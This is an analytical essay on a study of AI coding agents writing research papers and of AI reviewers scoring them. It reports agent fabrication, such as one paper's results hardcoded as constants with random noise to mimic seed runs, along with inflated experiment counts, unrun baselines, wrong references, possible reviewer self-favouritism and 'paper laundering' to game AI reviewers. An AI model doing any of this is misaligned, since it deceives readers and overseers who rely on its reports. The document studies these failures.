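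SAR's 60% is also well below the 75% that Jiang and Ng found on the same measure, and the difference is probably too large to be chance. One likely reason is the choice of papers. Jiang and Ng drew theirs at random from all submissions and left out only three withdrawn papers that had no ratings, so their sample probably included weak papers that were later withdrawn. Such papers are easier to tell from accepted ones. The Cornell sample had no withdrawn papers, and its human ratings averaged 5.50 with the 32% weighting, against 5.14 for all ICLR 2025 papers after discussion. SAR may therefore be better at spotting poor papers than at ranking decent ones. In a test by Tang and colleagues, it gave 71 papers by the first version of The AI Scientist, from 2024, an average of only 2.29.

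The same weakness affects the share of papers that reached the acceptance threshold of 6. Zhang and colleagues report that 21% of Claude Code's papers reached it, along with 10% of Codex's, 1% of FARS's and none of Kimi Code's. But the average accepted human paper scored 5.59, so most accepted papers also scored below 6. If the scores are roughly normal, about 24% of the accepted human papers and 19% of the rejected ones would reach 6. Claude Code's 21% falls between the two, and a 6 from SAR is very weak evidence that ICLR would accept the paper.

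### What the written reviews recommended

SAR produces its review text and its score in different steps, so the two can disagree. Zhang and colleagues found papers that scored above 6 but whose reviews did not recommend acceptance, and papers that scored around 4.5 but whose reviews did. So they read all 419 reviews and labelled each one "accept" or "reject" by hand. They counted conditional and borderline recommendations to accept as "accept". When a review made no recommendation, they judged from its overall tone which way it leaned.

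| Papers | Labelled "accept" |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 76% |
| ICLR 2025, weighted | 60% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 52% |
| Claude Code | 41% |
| FARS | 22% |
| Codex | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 5% |

The labels separate human papers from agents' papers much better than the scores do. By score, Claude Code is level with the average human submission. By label, it is 19 percentage points behind, and FARS, Codex and Kimi Code all do far worse than even the rejected human papers. (Claude Code's own shortfall against the rejected papers, 41% to 52%, could easily be chance with only 39 papers.)

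Oddly, the labels are hardly any better than the scores at separating accepted human papers from rejected ones. If a tie counts as half a win, an accepted paper beats a rejected one 62% of the time by label and 60% by score. Whatever the labels measure differs more between human and agent papers than between accepted and rejected human papers.

When Zhang and colleagues searched SAR's reviews for common complaints, experimental design was the most common for all three agents, often because baselines were missing. The search also found 79 mentions of overclaiming for Kimi Code, 44 for Claude Code and 27 for Codex. SAR can find such faults without the code. It mostly checked whether the claims in one part of a paper matched the experiments described in another, and almost never questioned whether the results were genuine.

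The labelling could also have produced some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues don't report concealing each paper's authorship from the labellers, or having a second person label the reviews independently. A labeller who knows that an agent wrote a paper may read a lukewarm review as a rejection, but read similar words about a human paper as a borderline acceptance. They also don't report how many labels depended on tone. Relabelling the reviews with authorship hidden would settle the matter with fairly little work, since the reviews already exist.

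### A benchmark with 12 items

Codex's "DriftAnswer-Py" shows how a slight paper can do well with SAR. It is, according to its subtitle, a "12-Item Executable Pilot" of accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. It apparently tests whether old answers about Python still work after the libraries they rely on have changed. SAR gave it 6.30, well above the average for accepted human papers, and none of the 117 papers scored higher. The three agents that could also open its files gave it 4.67.

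With 12 items, each item accounts for about 8 percentage points. If half of the answers failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 25% to 75%. Twelve items may be enough to show that a larger study is feasible, but we can conclude almost nothing from them about Stack Overflow in general.

This problem is visible without the code, because the number of items is in the title. SAR's score must therefore reflect how it weighs evidence as well as the material it can't access. Zhang and colleagues think SAR rewards polished framing and treats honesty about a negative result as a strength, which they say human reviewers would not do.

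Their list of papers gives this a little support. The ten Codex papers with "pilot" or "negative" in the title average 5.02, compared with 4.89 for the agent's other 29. Claude Code's three papers with a negative result in the title average 5.97, compared with 5.41 for the rest. These differences are small and based on few papers, but SAR clearly didn't mark such papers down. The topic may also have helped. Datasets and benchmarks had the highest average SAR score of all 13 topics, at 5.79, and all three Codex papers on that topic scored at least 6.2.

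### How reliable are other AI reviewers?

Some AI reviewers have done better. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one, built by *The AI Scientist*'s developers, that combines five separate reviews by OpenAI's o4-mini model. The paper reports that it predicted ICLR's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, which is the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. The comparable human figure was 66%, from an experiment in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent the same papers to two separate committees. By the same measure, SAR's hand-labelled recommendations reach 62% (76% of the accepted papers right and 48% of the rejected ones). SAR comes closer to humans here than in the comparison of 60% with 91%, because this human figure comes from a second committee that had no part in the decision.

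A larger comparison, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), is less favourable to AI reviewers. It covers 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews. Average human scores predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for average AI scores, though the human scores again influenced the decision. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, against 4.3 for people. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with people's, so adding more AI reviewers mostly repeats the same opinion. SAR's correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer is much higher, probably because Jiang and Ng fitted its scores to human ratings.

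The Cornell comparison depends on whether an AI reviewer treats human and AI-written papers alike, which neither of these tests measured. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three AI reviewers all gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human papers. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the biggest lead. They preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. With only 30 judgements, on pairs chosen for their large score gaps, this is weak evidence of how large the bias is. But if SAR has the same bias, Claude Code's 5.45 is too high compared with the human 5.42.

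Rewriting can also raise a score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes "paper laundering", in which a language model receives a paper and its AI review, then rewrites the text to earn a better score without changing the science. The Cornell agents didn't have SAR's reviews, but they revised their papers in response to reviews by their own language model and could have unintentionally gained some of the same advantage.

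FARS offers the most direct check, because people and SAR have both scored its papers. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer reviewers, nearly all of whom had reviewed many papers, and received 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The volunteers gave the average paper 3.23, while SAR gave it 5.00. Yet the volunteers gave 16 papers (11%) an average of 6, the acceptance threshold, whereas SAR gave 6 or more to under 2%. Fourteen of those 16 papers had only one reviewer, however, and only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers averaged 6. The volunteers could also open FARS's code and logs, so their lower ratings may reflect stricter judgement, what they found in the files, or both.

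## What changed when reviewers could open the code and logs?

SAR could judge only what the agents had written about their experiments. Zhang and colleagues designed a second procedure, artifact-aware peer review (PR), in which reviewers could also read the code, logs and result files. Every agent's average score was lower under PR than under SAR. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAR substantially overrates the papers because it can't inspect these files. But access to the files was only one of several differences between the two procedures, so it may not explain the whole drop.

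### How the reviews worked

Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each reviewed every paper, including their own, for a total of 351 reviews. The reviewer guidelines condense the reviewer instructions of ICLR and four other venues and, like the author guidelines, have six versions for different fields. The reviewers could read an author's workspace but not change it, so they couldn't repair a script or overwrite a result file before judging it.

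Each reviewer marked nine dimensions:

- **The research itself:** novelty, soundness, significance and experimental rigor.
- **The write-up:** clarity, reproducibility and references (whether the paper discusses the right earlier work).
- **Honesty:** reference integrity (whether the cited works exist and have the right details) and results integrity (whether the reported results match the files).

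Under the guidelines, novelty is the most important dimension, and reviewers should not trust the author's own claims about it. A reviewer must run at least five different online searches, covering the paper's exact title, its core technique, the papers its main sources cite, the parts of its method in combination, and the last three years of the target conference. If a search turns up a very similar method, the novelty mark can't go above 4.

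To check results integrity, the reviewer must compare every number in the paper's tables with `results.json`. It must also confirm that the source code exists and does what the paper describes, look in the logs for signs of real training, and check that the figures show actual results. Some faults lead to automatic rejection, however good the idea is. They include references that don't exist, missing code with no explanation, code that can't produce the claimed results, and numbers that differ from those in the logs or result files.

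Nearly all of these checks involve reading files, not running anything. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text* that reading code can show whether a method is there, but not whether that code produced the reported results. For example, a script could write an invented number into `results.json`, and the paper's table would match the file. A careful reviewer might notice the script, but a result file left over from different code would be harder to catch. Shen and colleagues built an auditing tool that also runs the experiments. Running them isn't enough by itself, since a program can reproduce the reported number with a different method from the one in the paper.

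After the nine marks, the reviewer gave an overall score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Zhang and colleagues call this the ICLR scale, but it has no equivalent of ICLR's 5, which is for a paper just short of acceptance. A PR reviewer who thought a paper was just short of acceptance had to choose between a 4, which means "reject", and a 6, which means the paper needs revision.

### Lower scores and a different ranking

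| Author | SAR | PR (± standard error) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 ± 0.12 | −0.86 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 ± 0.06 | −0.42 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 ± 0.16 | −0.86 |

(The paper gives Claude Code's drop as 0.85, presumably from unrounded scores.) Claude Code led Codex by half a point under SAR but by only 0.08 under PR, a gap that could easily be chance. Kimi Code was last by a wide margin under both.

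"Post-Hoc Compression-Aware Differential Privacy", one of Kimi Code's privacy papers, received very different scores under the two procedures. It concerns training methods that limit what a compressed model can reveal about any individual in its data. SAR gave it 5.30, the highest score of any Kimi Code paper. Its PR score, the average from three reviewers, was 0.00, the lowest of all 117 papers. All three therefore gave it a zero, the score for work that is "trivial, wrong, or fabricated", including Kimi Code itself, which is usually a generous reviewer.

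But about one paper in five scored higher under PR than under SAR. One was a Kimi Code paper on testing for cause and effect, which scored 4.00 under PR and 2.00 under SAR, the lowest SAR score.

The two procedures hardly agree on which of an agent's papers are better. Across the published scores for individual papers, the correlation between SAR and PR is 0.24 for Claude Code, 0.12 for Codex and −0.04 for Kimi Code, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. PR's coarse scale is part of the reason. Each PR score is an average of three even numbers, so it can only move in steps of two-thirds of a point, and 37 of Codex's 39 papers scored either 4.00 or 4.67. That leaves very little variation to compare with the SAR scores. Even so, a single paper's score is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

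### Which agent did best on which dimension?

Claude Code scored highest on novelty (5.42) and significance (5.23). Codex led on the other seven dimensions, including reproducibility (7.65), results integrity (7.94) and reference integrity (8.41). Kimi Code was last on all nine. These scores fit the kinds of paper the agents wrote, since Codex's small empirical studies had more modest claims and were easier to check.

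Codex's papers earned nearly 8 for results integrity but only 4.51 overall. The overall score is not an average of the individual marks, and honest reporting evidently couldn't make up for a modest contribution.

Zhang and colleagues write that experimental rigor was the weakest dimension for all three agents, with average scores from 3.29 to 5.56. The guidelines define rigor as having at least two meaningful baselines, an ablation study, error bars, runs with several seeds, significance tests and fair comparisons.

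But rigor can't have been the weakest dimension for Codex. Codex led on rigor, so the 5.56 must be its own. Its marks for novelty and significance must both be lower, because the highest marks on those were Claude Code's 5.42 and 5.23. Rigor may still have been the weakest dimension for Claude Code and Kimi Code. For Codex, the reviewers' marks suggest that a lack of new or important ideas was the bigger problem.

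### Opposite trends on CPU and GPU topics

SAR and PR disagree about whether the agents wrote better papers on the five CPU topics or the eight GPU topics.

| Author | PR, CPU topics | PR, GPU topics | PR gap | SAR, CPU topics | SAR, GPU topics | SAR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.76 | 4.50 | +0.26 | 5.49 | 5.42 | +0.07 |
| Codex | 4.53 | 4.50 | +0.03 | 4.55 | 5.16 | −0.61 |
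| Kimi Code | 3.69 | 3.19 | +0.50 | 4.12 | 4.32 | −0.20 |

Most of these gaps are small for the number of papers behind them. Going by the standard errors on the website, only Codex's gap under SAR is more than twice its standard error. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. SAR's average was 0.40 points higher than PR's on the CPU topics and 0.90 higher on the GPU topics. If we count each topic as a single observation, the standard error of that half-point difference is about 0.18, so the difference is probably real. It is still 0.41 without the datasets and benchmarks topic, where SAR's scores were most generous.

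Zhang and colleagues think that agents can write more polished papers in established fields such as computer vision, but that experiments on a GPU go wrong more often. A program may run out of memory or training may become unstable, leaving the agent with incomplete runs that only a reviewer with the files can see. This explanation is plausible and would account for both trends.

Another possible explanation is that SAR, which Jiang and Ng expect to be less accurate outside fields like machine learning, undervalues good papers on compilers, databases and operating systems. The PR reviewers had separate guidelines for these fields. Repeating the GPU topics on stronger chips doesn't help decide between the explanations. Codex's PR average was 4.26 on those chips, compared with 4.50 on the original hardware, but Codex had no real gap between CPU and GPU topics under PR to begin with.

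### Strict and lenient reviewers

PR scores depend heavily on the reviewer. The table below shows the average score each reviewer gave each author, with SAR for comparison.

| Author of the papers | Score from Codex | Score from Claude Code | Score from SAR | Score from Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.9 | 4.6 | 5.45 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.93 | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.24 | 5.0 |
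| All three | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.87 | 5.7 |

Kimi Code's scores were almost twice as high as Codex's for the same 117 papers. Codex and Claude Code gave no paper more than a 6, while Kimi Code went up to 8. Zhang and colleagues report that Codex found the most invented results, followed by Claude Code, and that human checks confirmed most of what these two flagged. Kimi Code found the fewest, its checks were the most superficial, and it sometimes raised false alarms.

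Kimi Code also can't have applied the automatic-rejection rule consistently. When the researchers inspected the artifacts themselves, they found some mismatch in every one of its papers. Yet Kimi Code gave those papers an average score of 5.0, which is possible only if at least a quarter of them got a 6 or an 8.

Do the agents favour their own papers? Zhang and colleagues think that general strictness matters much more, and they note that Kimi Code gave its own papers its lowest scores. But the other two reviewers also thought that Kimi Code's papers were the worst, so it could have been generous to itself and still put itself last. A fair test has to allow for both the strictness of the reviewer and the quality of the papers. The simplest way is an additive model, in which each reviewer adds or subtracts a fixed amount whoever wrote the paper:

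expected score = reviewer's average + author's average − overall average

For Codex reviewing Codex, the expected score is 2.90 + 4.53 − 4.16, or about 3.3, and the actual score was 3.9. All three agents scored their own papers higher than expected, by 0.62 points for Codex, 0.26 for Claude Code and 0.16 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from their published table.

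The formula calculates expected scores from averages that include the scores agents gave themselves, which hides part of any favouritism and spreads it across the other agents. We can avoid this by fitting the model only to the six scores agents gave one another, then predicting the three they gave themselves.

| Agent reviewing its own papers | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
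| Claude Code | 4.35 | 4.6 | +0.25 |
| Codex | 2.55 | 3.9 | +1.35 |
| Kimi Code | 5.05 | 5.0 | −0.05 |

The model fits the six other scores to within 0.05 points, so strictness and paper quality explain them almost completely. Each average covers 39 papers, so a difference of up to about 0.6 could be chance. Only Codex's score for its own papers is clearly higher than predicted, and this affects the ranking. If we replace all three self-given scores with the predicted ones, the PR averages become 4.48 for Claude Code, 4.08 for Codex and 3.38 for Kimi Code. Codex is then 0.4 points behind Claude Code instead of level with it.

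But Codex may have preferred its own papers because they had the fewest integrity faults. By the researchers' count, only 5 of them contradicted their artifacts in any way, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 39. Codex also found more integrity faults than any other reviewer. If it lowers its scores more for such faults than the other reviewers do, it will score its own papers relatively high without any favouritism.

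The average scores don't show which of these two explanations is right. If Codex penalized faults especially heavily, we might expect it to score Kimi Code's papers unusually far below Claude Code's. It scored them 1.0 points lower, but Kimi Code, the most lenient reviewer, scored them 1.2 points lower. However, Codex gave Kimi Code's papers an average of only 1.9, which left little room for a further penalty. And if one mismatch is enough for rejection, a paper with five need not score any lower. Codex might also give higher scores to small, cautious studies, whoever writes them.

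The reviews are public, so someone could test this on the 11 Claude Code papers that had no mismatch. If Codex scored those papers about as high as its own, after adjusting for quality, integrity would be the better explanation. If it still scored them lower, favouritism or taste would be more likely.

### Did access to the files lower the scores?

The reviewing model, instructions, scale, literature search and scoring method all changed between SAR and PR. SAR's formula pulls its scores towards the average human rating, whereas the PR reviewers chose a number directly. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores. The study can't separate their effects from the effect of opening the files, because it has no run in which the same three agents reviewed the papers without them.

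Kimi Code had the same access to the files as the other reviewers, but it scored each agent's papers about 0.8 points higher than SAR did. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, the study would have found that scores rise when reviewers can open the code.

A comparison with Claude Code weakens the objection that Kimi Code barely used the files and that the reviewers who did use them gave lower scores. Claude Code found many more invented results than Kimi Code and gave lower scores, but the difference in scores was nearly the same for every author: 1.6 points for Claude Code's own papers, 1.7 for Codex's and 1.8 for Kimi Code's. If the faults in the files explained the difference, it should have been much smaller for Codex's papers, which had few of them.

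The sizes of the agents' drops are mixed evidence on whether reviewers found faults in the files or scored on a stricter scale. Codex had the cleanest files and lost only half as much as the others, which is what we would expect if faults in the files caused the drops. But that smaller loss depends on the scores Codex gave its own papers. With the predicted scores in their place, the drops are 0.97 for Claude Code, 0.85 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Drops this similar look more like the effect of a stricter scale. How we read the main result therefore depends partly on whether Codex favours its own papers.

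Another study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), did include the missing control, although it measured how well a reviewer finds faults rather than what score it gives. The researchers collected projects by two earlier AI research systems and tested for four faults, such as letting test data leak into training. They used 200 cases for each fault, half of them with the fault, and planted some of the faults themselves. One AI auditor, following the same rules each time, judged the cases from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

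| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 51% | 74% |
| Faults found | 47% | 78% |
| False alarms | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Access to the code and logs improved its accuracy most for detecting leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80%. This is good evidence that the files help a reviewer find faults, and a newer model than the one Luo and colleagues used might benefit even more from them.

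But finding a fault doesn't necessarily lower the score. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten of the AI reviews quoted a wrong number, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Even when Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table, no reviewer's average score fell by as much as 10 points. Under the PR guidelines, by contrast, reviewers must reject papers whose numbers don't match. That rule may have affected the scores as much as access to the files did.

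The literature search could also have caused part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues found that SAR was worse than PR at finding related work and consistently gave higher marks for novelty, and a reviewer can discover that an idea is old without seeing the code. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose checks can be switched off one at a time. Switching off the literature check reduced the share of known problems it found by 14.6 percentage points, more than switching off any other check. Switching off code inspection made less difference overall, partly because many of the papers had no code to inspect.

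Human volunteers who reviewed papers by FARS along with the code and logs also found many ordinary weaknesses. Tang and colleagues found that the most common integrity problem was poor experimental design, which came up in 22.7% of the 282 reviews, while invented results came up in 7.4%. A reader can often spot a badly designed experiment from the paper alone.

To measure the effect of the files, someone would have to run the same three agents on the same 117 papers twice, once with the files and once without, using the same guidelines and scale. The round without files should leave out the results integrity checks, or reviewers might mark papers down for missing code. A third round, with the files but without automatic rejection, would show how much of the drop comes from that rule. The papers and their artifacts are already public, so the main work would be producing another 702 reviews.

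PR never scored a human paper, so we don't know whether Claude Code's 4.59 is below, level with or above what PR's reviewers would give an average ICLR submission whose code they could open. Finding out would require putting human papers through PR too. Zhang and colleagues write that both SAR and PR give agents' papers too much credit compared with human reviewers, but their own inspection looked at integrity and didn't rate the papers.

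## What was wrong with the experiments?

After the AI reviews, two of the researchers inspected each paper by hand, along with its artifacts and three PR reviews. They checked integrity (whether the results, settings and references were genuine) rather than novelty. Zhang and colleagues sort the experiments' weaknesses into fabricated results, underpowered experiments and plan/execution mismatches, and one paper can have all three.

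The inspectors used the reviews to decide where to look, so they probably missed some faults that no reviewer had flagged. If so, the true rates are somewhat higher than those below.

### Results and settings that the files contradict

The inspectors recorded a results mismatch when numbers in a paper differed from those in `results.json`, the logs or other output. They recorded a settings mismatch when a paper described a component missing from the code, or gave a setting, such as the learning rate, that differed from the configuration file.

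In their paper, Zhang and colleagues give mismatch rates of 31% for Claude Code, 5% for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code. These figures count only the papers with both kinds of mismatch. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues also list the papers with just one kind:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results mismatch only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Settings mismatch only | 10 | 1 | 5 |
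| Both | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| **Any mismatch** | **28 of 39 (72%)** | **5 of 39 (13%)** | **39 of 39 (100%)** |

No paper appears in more than one of the first three rows, so we can add them up. For Claude Code, the total is 6 + 10 + 12 = 28. Across all three agents, 72 of the 117 papers (62%) contradicted their own files in some way, and 44 (38%) had both kinds of mismatch.

The recount changes Claude Code's rate the most, more than doubling it. It also lowers the ratio between Kimi Code and Codex. The study's abstract describes a spread of about 15 times, which comes from comparing 30 Kimi Code papers with 2 Codex papers. If any mismatch counts, the comparison is 39 with 5, or about eight times. The larger ratio also depended heavily on single papers, since a third Codex paper with both faults would have reduced it from 15 to 10.

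The study calls this group of faults "fabricated results", which is too strong for some of them. An agent might change a setting halfway through the experiments and forget to update the text, which is careless but isn't invention. Even without the papers that had only a settings mismatch, 18 of Claude Code's papers (46%), 4 of Codex's (10%) and 34 of Kimi Code's (87%) reported numbers that didn't match the files. Some of those numbers could have come from an earlier run that the agent later overwrote. We can't use the rates to work out how often an agent made something up, only how often a reader would be wrong to trust a paper.

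### An experiment that never happened

An innocent explanation is much less plausible for "DU-VPT", one of Kimi Code's computer vision papers. It concerns test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts itself during use to pictures that differ from those it trained on, such as blurred or foggy ones. According to its title, DU-VPT does this by tuning "visual prompts", a small set of extra inputs to the model, guided by estimates of the model's uncertainty.

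Zhang and colleagues found the benchmark results already written into the code as constants. The program generated the results of individual runs by drawing random numbers close to those constants, without using an image model. The published results matched the constants almost exactly.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the code lists a method's accuracy as 70%. The program might then draw 69.6, 70.3 and 70.1 as the results of three runs, and the paper would report an average of 70.0 with a small standard deviation. Readers would see what looks like ordinary variation between random seeds, which is what a careful reviewer wants to see.

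The paper also reported analyses for which the researchers found neither code nor logs. One was meant to measure forgetting, which is how much of its earlier knowledge a model loses as it adapts. Another gave the method's accuracy at identifying the type of change in the pictures.

Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal that the results were invented, because the program would only draw new numbers around the same constants. Somebody has to read the script and notice that it never evaluates a model. ReAgent, the auditing tool by Shen and colleagues, uses a paper's claims to guide this kind of reading.

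SAR, which reviewed only the text, gave "DU-VPT" 4.40, slightly above Kimi Code's average. The PR reviewers gave it 2.67, well below their average for Kimi Code.

### Real code, wrong claims

Kimi Code's "UniSched" is about scheduling, or deciding which program runs on which processor core, in computers that use CXL, a standard for connecting extra memory. Its method sorts programs into types using the processor's built-in performance counters. The paper had code for this method, but the researchers found bugs in the sorting step.

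The results and settings in the paper didn't match the files either. For example, the result files recorded migrations, although the method described in the paper implied there should be none. Zhang and colleagues also cite "UniSched" as a case where Kimi Code reported baselines it never ran.

Claude Code's clearest failure of this kind was overstating the scale of an experiment. In "The Algebra of Compiler Passes", a study of what happens when a compiler's steps run twice or in a different order, it claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. Many of the programs were also synthetic, so the findings may not apply to the software people actually compile. Some of the references contained errors.

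The researchers suggest that agents may inflate their claims to compensate when an experiment produces weak evidence. That would explain this paper, but one case isn't enough to confirm it. A better test would compare mismatch rates between runs where the experiments failed and runs where they worked.

Zhang and colleagues also use the compiler paper to argue that reviewers need the artifacts, because nobody could have discovered the missing 67 programs from the text. That is true, but the reviewers who had the artifacts gave the paper 5.33, well above Claude Code's PR average of 4.59. Their three scores added up to 16, so at least one reviewer gave it a 6 or higher. Given the automatic-rejection rule, that reviewer must have missed the problem or decided it didn't matter.

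### Real papers with the wrong authors

The inspectors also counted papers with at least one "fake reference", and found 14 by Claude Code (36%), 3 by Codex (8%) and 28 by Kimi Code (72%). (The study's introduction mislabels Kimi Code's pair of figures. The 77% is the share of papers with both kinds of mismatch, and the 72% is the share with a fake reference.)

The term covers references to works that don't exist and references with invented authors or other wrong details. Zhang and colleagues explain on the website that most of the problems were of the milder kind, in which the cited paper existed but the agent had given the wrong authors or conference.

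Such errors matter less than an invented source, because a reader can still find the work by its title. But they should have been easy to avoid, since the agents were required to look up every work before citing it. An agent that lists the wrong authors for a real paper probably wrote the reference from memory.

Counting papers rather than references makes Kimi Code look better than it should, because its papers had the fewest references and so the fewest chances to get one wrong. If errors were spread at random, the paper counts would imply that about 11% of Kimi Code's references were faulty, compared with 3% of Claude Code's and less than 1% of Codex's. Errors probably cluster in certain papers, which would make all three shares higher.

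### Small experiments and unfinished plans

The researchers called a paper underpowered if its experiments, even when honest, were too limited for its subject. Typical signs were a single small dataset where readers would expect several, one model size where they would expect a range, or one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. They also counted papers as underpowered if they presented themselves as pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence.

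A plan/execution mismatch means the agent didn't do something it had planned, such as running a baseline or an ablation. The table gives both rates and the average number of experiments each agent planned per paper. The counts for CPU and GPU topics come from the percentages Zhang and colleagues published.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
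| **Underpowered** | **25.6%** | **41.0%** | **82.1%** |
| CPU topics | 2 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| GPU topics | 8 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| **Plan/execution mismatch** | **17.9%** | **20.5%** | **33.3%** |
| CPU topics | 2 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPU topics | 5 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but had by far the most underpowered papers. Planning many experiments doesn't guarantee strong evidence, because the agent may use tiny datasets or a single seed, or never run the experiments.

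Codex's 41% needs careful interpretation, because the definition counts some papers partly for being open about their small size. Seven of Codex's titles contain "pilot" or "feasibility", and those papers could make up nearly half of the 16 the researchers flagged. Their evidence is thin, but a reader who sees "pilot" in the title expects that, whereas a reader of the compiler paper would believe it covered 87 programs. The gap between Codex and Claude Code is also small enough to be chance.

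Underpowered papers were more common on GPU topics (56%) than on CPU topics (40%). This was true for all three agents, though the difference was negligible for Codex. The researchers think GPU topics require broader experiments, which is plausible, but a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

The rates of plan/execution mismatch are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high rate to overambitious planning and Codex's lower rate to its short plans. But Claude Code planned almost twice as many experiments as Codex and had a slightly lower rate. Relative to the number of experiments planned, Codex had the most papers with a mismatch, at 3.6 per 100 experiments, compared with 2.5 for Kimi Code and 1.7 for Claude Code. The gaps between the agents could all be due to chance, so we can't conclude much from them about whether ambitious planning leaves plans unfinished.

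The researchers also defined a mismatch more broadly than they counted it. Their definition covers artifacts that differ from the plan "or from the manuscript that follows it", so every paper with a results or settings mismatch would qualify. That includes all 39 of Kimi Code's papers, yet they counted only 13. They must have applied a narrower test, probably limited to baselines, ablations and components that were missing altogether. An agent that invented the results of a planned experiment might then have counted as fabricating results but not as abandoning its plan, and the 33% would understate how much of its planned work Kimi Code skipped.

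On the website, Zhang and colleagues name missing baselines and unfinished plans as the main reasons for the low marks on experimental rigor. But by their own counts, only 24% of all papers had a plan/execution mismatch, while 50% were underpowered and 62% contradicted their files. They give no count for missing baselines.

### Does Codex invent less because it attempts less?

The agent with the fewest contradictions also planned the fewest experiments, and the researchers see a connection. Their example is "Do Corruption-Family Text Residuals Help Zero-Shot CLIP?", one of Codex's computer vision papers. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. "Zero-shot" means it sorts pictures into categories without training on those categories. Codex apparently tested whether adjusting the descriptions to the type of damage in a picture, such as blur, improves the results.

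The test used one version of CLIP, with its internal settings unchanged, and one dataset, CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny pictures in ten categories. The researchers found the experiment well controlled but much too narrow to support a general conclusion, and they found the idea close to existing methods. The paper scored 5.00 from SAR and 4.00 from the PR reviewers.

An agent that runs a small experiment, with one model and one dataset, can usually finish it, so its tables have no gaps to fill with invented numbers. It also has fewer settings to keep track of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Codex's low fabrication rate is partly due to its conservative experiments.

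"Part" seems right, and probably a small part. Suppose that each planned experiment carried the same risk of a mismatch, whichever agent planned it. Codex had 34 clean papers out of 39 with 5.7 experiments per paper. At the same risk per experiment, the expected share of papers with a mismatch would be:

- **Claude Code:** 1 − (34/39)^(10.6/5.7) = 23%
- **Kimi Code:** 1 − (34/39)^(13.2/5.7) = 27%

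The actual shares were 72% and 100%. The number of experiments therefore explains only a little of the difference, unless the risk rises steeply as plans grow. It might, because an agent running out of time has more reason to cut corners. The calculation also ignores that the agents' experiments differed in difficulty. A much better test would be to give Codex one of Kimi Code's plans and check whether its numbers still matched the files.

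There is some evidence that an agent can be ambitious without making unsupported claims. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a later system whose checks are meant to stop such claims from spreading from one stage of research to the next. The system continues, revises or ends an experiment depending on the evidence. In its developers' own comparison, it had 5 "issue events", while other autonomous research systems had between 11 and 27. It also improved results on a task of matching different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

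### The comparison that was missing

All three agents tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. This is a serious weakness, because beating an old method is weak evidence that a new one is worth using. Unlike the other faults, this one can't be blamed on an experiment going wrong, since the agent had found a better baseline and didn't use it.

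"Characterizing Operator Interaction Effects in Data Cleaning Pipelines" studies how the steps used to prepare a table of data for model training affect one another. Common steps include filling in missing values and putting columns on a common scale. The researchers found the paper very similar to the closest earlier work, a method called ShapleyPipe, which Claude Code neither cited nor compared with its own work.

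*ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the choice and order of operations both matter. On one dataset, the same three operations gave 74.3% accuracy in one order and 71.7% in another. Trying every sequence is rarely practical, since 25 operations and six positions allow more than 244 million of them.

Their solution uses Shapley values to measure how much each operation contributes to the model's accuracy. For each position in the sequence, they estimate how much accuracy changes, on average, when a given operation fills that position, compared with leaving it empty. To keep the search manageable, they first choose the order of broad categories, such as scaling or filling in missing values, and then pick a specific operation within each. On 18 datasets, ShapleyPipe did 3.6% better than the best earlier method based on reinforcement learning, in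 which a program learns by trial and error.

Chang and colleagues dated their paper 3 November 2025, about six and a half months before the first version of the Cornell study, so the literature search that the guidelines required should have covered it. Claude Code was also familiar with the technique, since it used Shapley values in both of its "ShapleyPass" papers on compilers.

Without this comparison, a reader can't tell what the data cleaning paper adds. The PR reviewers also gave it an average of 5.33, so at least one scored it 6 or higher, although their guidelines required at least five searches for similar work. A missing citation is hard to notice if you don't already know the work, even with access to the code.

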